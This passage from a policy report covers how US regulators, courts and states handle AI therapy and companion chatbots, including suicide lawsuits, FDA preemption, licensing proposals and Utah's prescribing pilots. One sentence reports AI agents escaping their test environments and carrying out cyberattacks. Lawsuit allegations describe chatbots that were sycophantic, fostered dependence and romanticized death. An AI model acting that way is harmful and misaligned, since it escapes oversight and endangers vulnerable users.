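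Makers of companion and general-purpose chatbots have changed their products more, under pressure from both lawsuits and legislators. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Two months later, Character.AI barred minors from open-ended conversations, which may also protect it from further litigation (Fortune, 2026). These changes affect far more people than a therapy app's departure from Illinois, but Character.AI's ban works only if the company can tell which users are minors.

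### The FTC and health claims

The FTC Act prohibits deceptive advertising of health products and services, including apps that the FDA does not regulate. A company must have evidence for a health claim before making it. Under its 2022 guidance, the FTC generally expects that evidence to include randomized controlled trials in people. A company that advertised its wellness chatbot as "clinically proven to reduce anxiety" based only on a survey of its users would therefore risk violating the Act.

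The FTC could challenge a company that advertises a chatbot as a therapist without adequate evidence, as it has done with other products. In 2016 the maker of Lumosity, a set of brain-training games, paid $2 million to settle FTC charges that it lacked adequate evidence for claims about preventing memory loss. In 2024 the agency accused DoNotPay of advertising a "robot lawyer" without testing whether its work was as good as a human lawyer's. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000.

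The FTC has little to disprove when a company makes no specific promises. It can still call a practice unfair without proving that the company said anything false, but it must show substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh. In 2021, the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not use its main route to federal court to obtain refunds. The agency also generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim.

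In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots. It ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how they test for harm to children and teenagers, make money from users' engagement and inform parents about risks. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. It had published no report by late October 2026, according to Moen.

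On 30 September 2026, the FTC confirmed a broader investigation into whether products from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies put consumers at risk, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026). Two weeks later, Washenko (2026) reported in *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* that the agency had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The investigation could lead to charges, but it may have little to do with mental health. CBS News links it to general concern about AI safety and to AI agents that escaped their test environments and carried out cyberattacks.

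### The lawsuits against Character.AI

The first prominent case began in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had rehired them that year. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle her case and several others, according to Fortune. The terms are not public.

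*Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI entered bankruptcy in October 2026 and is seeking a buyer. A bankruptcy filing normally pauses lawsuits against the company, and people with injury claims may have to share the sale proceeds with other creditors. A family with a strong case against a small chatbot company may therefore recover little, which gives plaintiffs a reason to sue its larger partners as well.

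Garcia's case gives some support for doing so. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group that represented her, says the judge found she had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the dangers. That finding only let the claims continue, but it should interest any company that supplies the model behind someone else's therapy chatbot.

### The lawsuits against OpenAI

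In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Seven more suits followed that November. In one, the family of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin alleges that ChatGPT encouraged him in the hours before he died. A California court put twelve cases before a single judge in February 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). By 1 December there were 33, and MLex reported in July that lawyers expected at least 50.

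One of the newest lawsuits against OpenAI concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the suit alleges that ChatGPT took on the role of a philosophy mentor, romanticized death and did not end the conversation when he asked whether he should kill himself. Tech Justice Law (2026) filed the suit in October 2026, along with suits for Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who say that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis and that they are now recovering.

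A separate federal suit concerns Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself. In April 2026, the judge refused OpenAI's request to wait for a related state case (Daily Journal, 2026). In another suit, filed in October, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT effectively practiced medicine without a license when it designed a schedule for reducing her medication (Law360, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). If a court accepted that theory, plaintiffs might use it against general-purpose chatbots that act as unlicensed therapists, even in states without an AI therapy law.

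None of these suits concerns a chatbot that its maker sold as therapy.

States have also begun to sue OpenAI. Florida was first, in June 2026, and its attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation of the company, according to Rinkerman (2026). Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, write that the suits mainly accuse the company of falsely presenting its products as safe, particularly to parents. The complaints describe sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as ways to make users dependent.

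None of these nine states is among the seven that restricted AI therapy. In Arizona, the governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill a few months before the attorney general sued. A state can therefore act against a chatbot company without a special law, if it can show that the company misled people. Unlike the families, a state suing over deception may not have to show that ChatGPT caused a particular death.

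### What the families have to prove

Most of the families rely on three long-established theories:

- **Defective design.** The product was more dangerous than it should have been, for example because it kept a suicidal user talking. In strict product liability, the family does not have to prove that the company was careless.
- **Failure to warn.** The company knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users about it.
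- **Negligence.** The company did not take reasonable care, for example by releasing a model without enough safety testing.

Under all three, the family must show that the company's fault helped cause the death. In the Raine case, OpenAI disputes that it did. The company said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed the boy to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The referrals could help the company, but they could also help the family, because they suggest that the software repeatedly detected danger and the conversations continued anyway.

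OpenAI has also argued that it had no duty to prevent harm it could not foresee. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it said it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A therapy chatbot's maker would find this defense harder to use after a suicide, because a company that sells treatment for depression expects some of its users to be suicidal.

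### Is a chatbot a product, and is its output speech?

Whether ChatGPT counts as a product affects how much the families must prove. Product liability law traditionally covers physical goods, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the families would lose their strict liability claims but could still try to prove negligence. No ruling on this question had been reported in the coordinated California cases by the start of December 2026.

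The best-known ruling on both questions came in Garcia's case in May 2025. Judge Anne Conway treated Character.AI as a product, but only where the claims concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas its characters expressed. A missing age check easily counts as a defect in the app. Excessive agreement with users is harder to classify, because it results from the company's training but reaches the user as words.

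Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' replies. Conway was not persuaded, writing that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", as quoted by Futurism. She dismissed a claim that they had intentionally inflicted emotional distress but let most of the case continue.

This was an early decision by one trial judge. The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments* (2025) reports that she rejected the free speech defense "at least for now". The settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review her decision, and other judges do not have to follow her reasoning. If a higher court decides that chatbot replies are protected speech, companies could use that decision against state laws as well as lawsuits. A ban on AI therapy would be an obvious target, because therapy consists largely of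 talking. A rule that only requires a company to say its chatbot is AI would probably be easier to defend.

### How FDA authorization could displace state rules

Section 521 of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act stops states from setting safety or effectiveness requirements for a device that differ from, or add to, federal ones. This preemption can also block lawsuits, because a jury verdict that a design is unsafe works like a state requirement to change it.

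A company's protection from patients' lawsuits depends on how its device reached the market. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that premarket approval blocks most of these suits, because the FDA has reviewed that particular device for safety. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's own rules. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the court held that 510(k) clearance generally gives no such protection, because the FDA reviews whether the device is equivalent to an older one.

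The De Novo route, which the first therapy chatbot would probably take, falls between the two, and the outcome would depend largely on how specific the FDA's special controls were. In 1997 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA's detailed rules for tampon warnings blocked a claim that the maker should have warned users differently. If the FDA prescribed the wording of a chatbot's suicide warning, a family might likewise be unable to claim that the wording should have been different. The family could probably still sue over a faulty crisis filter, unless the FDA had set a specific standard for that too.

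Premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk class of devices, would give companies the most legal protection. Michael Abrams had warned the FDA's advisers about this kind of protection, but he wanted therapy chatbots to start in that class.

It is less clear whether Illinois could ban a chatbot that the FDA had authorized. Under the FDA's regulations, section 521 does not displace state licensing of the healing professions, and Illinois could describe its act as a licensing law. The chatbot's maker could reply that the state was really banning a device. Courts have ruled both ways on drugs, which fall under different provisions. In 2014 a federal judge stopped Massachusetts from banning an opioid painkiller that the FDA had approved, but in 2025 an appeals court let West Virginia restrict the abortion pill mifepristone. For now the question is theoretical, because the FDA has authorized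 no therapy chatbot. A wellness app is subject to no FDA requirements that could displace a state's. Participation in TEMPO does not amount to authorization, so Limbic would have difficulty using section 521 against the Illinois ban.

### The attempts to override state AI laws

Congress considered a much broader override of state law in 2025. The House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing many state AI laws as part of a budget bill, but the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1. A later attempt to attach a similar measure to a defense bill also failed.

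In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the administration has to persuade a judge or Congress to do so. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the order had probably contributed to one lawsuit, in Colorado, by the middle of 2026. The Justice Department had taken no other action, and the Commerce Department had not published its list.

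The administration has also pressured states informally. Intelligibberish's *After Teen Suicides, States Are Racing to Regulate AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) describes a reported letter to a Utah legislative leader opposing a bill that would make AI developers publish child protection plans. The order's exception for child safety limits only the legislation the White House was to propose to Congress, not the laws the task force may challenge, although the article suggests that it may protect chatbot laws.

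As of early December 2026, Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding state chatbot rules, so those rules remain in force unless a court blocks them. If Congress passes one and keeps the exception, the safeguards for minors in companion chatbot laws would be the most likely to survive. The bans on AI therapy would be more likely to be overridden because they apply mainly to adults.

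## Should the FDA be the regulator, or would another system work better?

The FDA is probably the best regulator for chatbots sold as treatment, because it can demand a trial before patients use them. It is poorly suited to regulating general-purpose chatbots, whose makers do not claim to treat anyone. Some researchers would instead license clinical AI the way states license doctors. Utah is testing a similar idea with AI that renews or writes prescriptions. Its method would be hard to apply to therapy, because nobody can approve each chatbot reply before the patient reads it.

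The four main proposals differ in when someone checks a chatbot and which chatbots they reach.

| Proposal | Main check | Would it reach ChatGPT? | New federal law needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend device rules to any chatbot that in practice gives therapy | FDA review before sale | Yes, if courts or Congress agreed | Probably |
| Keep device rules narrow | FTC and lawsuits, mostly after release | Only through consumer law | No |
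| License clinical AI | Exams, supervised practice, renewal | Only if the law defined therapy by what software does | Yes, for a national license |
| Put duties on developers of general-purpose chatbots | Required safeguards, and liability for harm | Yes | Yes, for national duties |

### Extending the device rules

Stanford Law School's *JAMA Report Co-Authored by Stanford Professor Michelle Mello Calls for Stronger Oversight* (2025) lists expanded FDA oversight among the main recommendations of a 2025 report on health AI in JAMA, the American Medical Association's journal. Some patient advocates, such as Sneha Dave, would go further and treat companion chatbots as devices. Under this approach, a company could not avoid review by calling its therapy "wellness".

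The main objection is that the FDA would have trouble deciding what to review. Device law treats each function of a product separately, but ChatGPT has no separate therapy function for the agency to review. The same model answers questions about grief and about spreadsheets. General-purpose models probably do not meet existing device rules, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. The cheapest way for a company to comply might be to make its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings, which would leave some users with nobody to talk to.

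The FDA would also face a legal fight. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If the FDA argued that OpenAI "intends" ChatGPT to treat depression because many people use it that way, a court would decide for itself whether the statute allows that reading.

### Keeping the device rules narrow

In its comments on the August discussion paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that the FDA should decide whether each software function is legally a device before ranking its risk. It also asks the FDA to clarify that a product is not a device merely because it uses generative AI, is used in a clinical setting, or has safeguards. The point about safeguards is a good one, because companies would have a reason to leave a suicide filter out of a wellness app if adding it could turn the app into a device.

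Some generative AI features already fall outside FDA review. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom began using generative AI to give personalized wellness recommendations to users of its over-the-counter glucose sensors. Dexcom told MedTech Dive that the feature did not need a submission to the FDA.

Narrow rules keep simple tools cheap and let the FDA concentrate on products that claim to treat disease. But the FTC acts mostly after release and against false claims, so a company that makes no claims about therapy could release a chatbot without outside testing, even if it handles crises badly.

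### Duties on general-purpose chatbots

Lawmakers could instead regulate these chatbots directly, regardless of how their makers describe them. Two Senate bills from 2025 take this approach. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law. Classifying them as products would settle one of the main disputes in the families' lawsuits against OpenAI. The GUARD Act, from Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would ban companion chatbots for minors and prohibit chatbots from claiming to be licensed professionals, such as therapists.

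Neither bill would require a developer to show in advance that its chatbot handles a crisis well. Lawmakers could add this by requiring developers to publish results from an independent crisis test before release, without requiring the FDA to approve every general-purpose model. Companies might challenge such requirements as limits on speech.

Alon Bergman, a health policy researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, raises a different objection to regulating models. In an interview with Penn LDI, the university's health policy institute, he discussed an executive order under which developers could volunteer their most powerful models for federal review before release. He argued that such a review checks the model, while "clinical risk lives at the deployment layer", meaning in the finished product and the place where people use it. This is a good reason not to rely on model tests when a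 therapy company builds its product on a rented model. The objection applies less to ChatGPT, since OpenAI both builds the model and runs the product.

### Licensing AI like a clinician

Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel proposed a national license for autonomous clinical AI in JAMA in April 2026. Bergman described to Penn LDI how it would work for an AI that provides primary care in a rural clinic:

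1. The AI takes all three parts of the US medical licensing exam and any relevant specialty exams. It must score at least as well as the median recent human candidate.
2. It works in the clinic under supervision, as a newly graduated doctor does, while clinicians review its cases.
3. It receives a license for specified tasks in that setting. It might take histories and recommend next steps, for example, but not prescribe without a clinician.
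4. It must renew the license every year or two, and monitoring continues throughout.

Under Bergman's proposal, Congress would create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight, funded by developer fees, within the federal health department. Its certification would bind the states, which would still make rules on matters such as supervision. Bergman's main argument is that AI that works alone could treat patients who have no clinician, while AI that assists clinicians can stretch the existing workforce only so far.

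An earlier paper, *Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025), suggests a federal digital licensing board but gives existing regulators more of the work. According to Penn LDI, the FDA could still assess products before release, selected health systems could supervise their first use, and state medical boards could handle discipline. The supervising clinician and institution would be liable for higher-risk functions and restricted licenses, and the developer would become liable as the AI gained independence.

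Bakul Patel of Google and David Blumenthal of Harvard also favor oversight modeled on clinicians' training. They call device frameworks "ill equipped" for generative AI (Craven, 2026, *Experts propose new framework for overseeing genAI health tools*). Google has a commercial interest in the outcome, but academics without that interest have reached similar conclusions.

An exam would probably filter out very few products, because leading models can already outscore most human candidates on multiple-choice medical questions. Supervised practice would be a more useful test, but it would also be hard to adapt to chatbots. Many states require clinical social workers to complete about 3,000 hours of supervised experience. A chatbot with 1,000 users who each talked to it for an hour a day would reach that total in three days, and its supervisors would need far longer to read the conversations.

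A license also works partly because its holder fears losing it. Software has no career to lose, so the threat would have to target the company. But suspending one popular chatbot could interrupt treatment for thousands of patients, whereas suspending a therapist affects a few dozen.

Licensing has one advantage over device law, which is that states can punish people who practice a profession without a license even if they call the work something else. A licensing law that defined therapy by what the software does could therefore cover a chatbot marketed as a wellness product. The definition would have to be narrow enough to exclude chatbots that only comfort a sad user.

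Some proposed state laws would make licensing much easier for companies. The Cicero Institute's *AI Clinical Services Act* (2026), a think tank's model bill, would create a state board that licenses AI in three classes with four levels of autonomy. The board would have to decide on a complete application within 90 days, and it would need a two-thirds vote to adopt any rule restricting what AI may do. This requirement would let a minority of members block a new safety rule after patients had been harmed.

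### Can the FDA regulate software that does a doctor's job?

The FDA regulates medical products, and the states regulate the practice of medicine. A therapy chatbot blurs this division. According to Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*, the FDA avoided this issue in its discussion paper, and some legal experts have since raised concerns about its authority over devices that can perform a doctor's duties. They also worry that it will be unclear which regulator is in charge.

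The FDA's basic authority over a chatbot sold to treat depression looks secure. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act bars the agency from interfering when a health care practitioner prescribes or uses a legally marketed device for a patient, but it does not exempt the device itself from review. In 2014 a federal appeals court rejected a Colorado clinic's argument that it was practicing medicine when it treated patients with their own cultured stem cells. The court held that the cell mixture was still a drug that the FDA could regulate.

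The FDA would have a weaker claim to authority if it appeared to be certifying a practitioner. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating genAI devices* reports that the agency describes its proposed competency tests as inspired only "at a high level" by how clinicians earn their credentials, and adapted to device law. Testing whether a chatbot recognizes suicidal users is ordinary product testing, but deciding how many patients a psychologist may supervise through it looks more like regulating a profession, so the FDA might need the states' help with that.

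The *Clinical AI Services Act*, a model state bill from ALEC, a group that drafts legislation for conservative state lawmakers, would treat clinical AI as a professional service "rather than a federally regulated commercial device." A state can license such a service, but it cannot remove a product from the federal definition of a device by renaming it.

The Healthy Technology Act of 2025, a bill in Congress, would divide regulation between the FDA and the states. As Bressman and colleagues explain, it would let AI prescribe drugs without human sign-off, but only if both the state and the FDA had authorized it. The FDA would judge the product, and the state would decide whether software may prescribe. The bill covers only prescribing, but Congress could divide the regulation of AI therapy the same way.

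Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would instead loosen federal control. It would let AI developers obtain waivers from federal regulations for up to ten years, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. If the waivers extended to device rules, a therapy chatbot could be sold for a decade without ordinary FDA review. All four of these bills date from 2025, and any that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse.

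### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah's Office of AI Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, with up to two one-year extensions, if the agency that enforces the rule agrees. Utah does not license AI, but the resulting pilots resemble supervised practice under a narrow license, except that no exam is required. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* and a Utah Department of Commerce briefing describe how human review decreases as the AI builds a record of good performance.

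| Company | What the AI does | Review at first | Review later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common drugs | A physician checks each renewal, for the first 250 in each drug group | The AI sends renewals to the pharmacist directly |
| Legion Health | Renews some psychiatric drugs, such as common antidepressants | A physician checks the first 250 before they are sent; more than 98% agreement required | Physicians check the next 1,000 afterward, with more than 99% agreement required, then a monthly sample |
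| Nolla Health | Diagnoses mild acne and prescribes creams | Two physicians approve every prescription | Weekly review afterward, then monthly checks of at least 10% |

The Nolla pilot, which Utah approved in October 2026, goes furthest because the AI writes new prescriptions. Nolla can apply to leave the first stage only after the AI has agreed with physicians at least 95 percent of the time across hundreds of cases and missed no "hard stops". These are facts that exclude a patient from automated treatment, such as pregnancy or being under 18. The service starts at $4.99 a month (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*).

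Some of Utah's conditions are stricter than federal device rules. A company must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, while the FDA usually allows 30 days. Physicians must then go back to approving every prescription. Patients can ask to speak to a physician at any hour, free of charge. Each prescription goes out under a human physician's license, so someone is clearly responsible for it.

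Doctronic's pilot began less carefully. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only once the system was live, and it urged the state to suspend the program immediately. The state kept the program running and promised to involve the board more. It has since tightened the rule for leaving the first stage, which originally required 250 renewals in total, or little more than one for each drug on Doctronic's list. Doctronic now needs 250 renewals in each group of drugs.

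In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and physicians agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That agreement rate would fall well short of the 98 percent Utah requires from Legion. The sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, so the state has started an independent review. The result is a good argument for staged review, because physicians saw those cases before the AI could act alone.

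### What would differ for therapy

A patient can wait while two physicians approve an acne cream, but a therapy chatbot has to reply within seconds, too fast for a clinician to approve each message first. Clinicians could read the conversations afterward, but if 100 patients used a chatbot as much as the average Therabot participant did, they would send about 26,000 messages.

An agreement rate would also mean less for a mental health chatbot. Physicians can usually say whether a patient should stay on a blood pressure drug, but two good therapists might answer the same sad message differently. Utah could measure agreement on a narrower decision, such as whether a user needs human help that day.

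Hard stops would be less reliable too. A patient can report age or pregnancy on a form, but a chatbot often has to infer suicidal intent from a conversation. Suppose a pilot enrolled 300 people, 15 of them had a crisis, and the chatbot recognized all 15. Its true miss rate could still be as high as 18 percent, because failures at that rate or lower might not show up in only 15 crises. A therapy pilot would need far more patients than an acne pilot, or many simulated crises in addition to the real ones.

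Utah's chatbot pilot, ElizaChat, offers students emotional support in participating school districts, with parental consent, and alerts a trusted adult if a student seems to be at high risk. Utah Office of AI Policy's *ElizaChat* states that the AI "does not provide therapy". If the app has a conversation that only a licensed therapist may lead, the company has 30 days to correct the problem and must connect the user with a therapist, according to TechBuzz News (2024). Utah does not allow this app to provide therapy to students, although it allows another AI to renew a patient's antidepressant.

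For mental health chatbots in general, Utah relies on its 2025 law rather than a license, because no licensing standards exist for AI products. KUER (2025) reports that the law's best practices include involving therapists in development and ensuring that a chatbot poses no greater risk than a human therapist would. The comparison is fair in principle but hard to apply, because nobody routinely measures how often therapists miss a crisis.

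### What Germany has settled

Germany has done more than the United States to limit how long a digital treatment may remain unproven. Since 2020, doctors and psychotherapists there have been able to prescribe apps from an official list, and public health insurers must pay for them. To be listed, an app must already be a legal medical device under European rules. The federal drug and device agency then has three months to decide.

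In Germany, a company with promising but incomplete evidence can get a provisional listing for 12 months, which the agency can extend by up to 12 more. By the end of that period, the company must show a benefit in a study with a comparison group, or the agency removes the app from the list. The FDA's TEMPO pilot does not require a comparison group. Germany also bans makers of listed apps from using patients' data for advertising, which a US maker not covered by HIPAA may be able to do.

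The German system has weaknesses that the FDA should not copy. A company may compare its app with no treatment at all, which tends to make the product look better. The system also does not cover general-purpose chatbots, because European law defines a device mainly by the purpose its maker states. US law may be broader here, since the FDA can look beyond the maker's claims.
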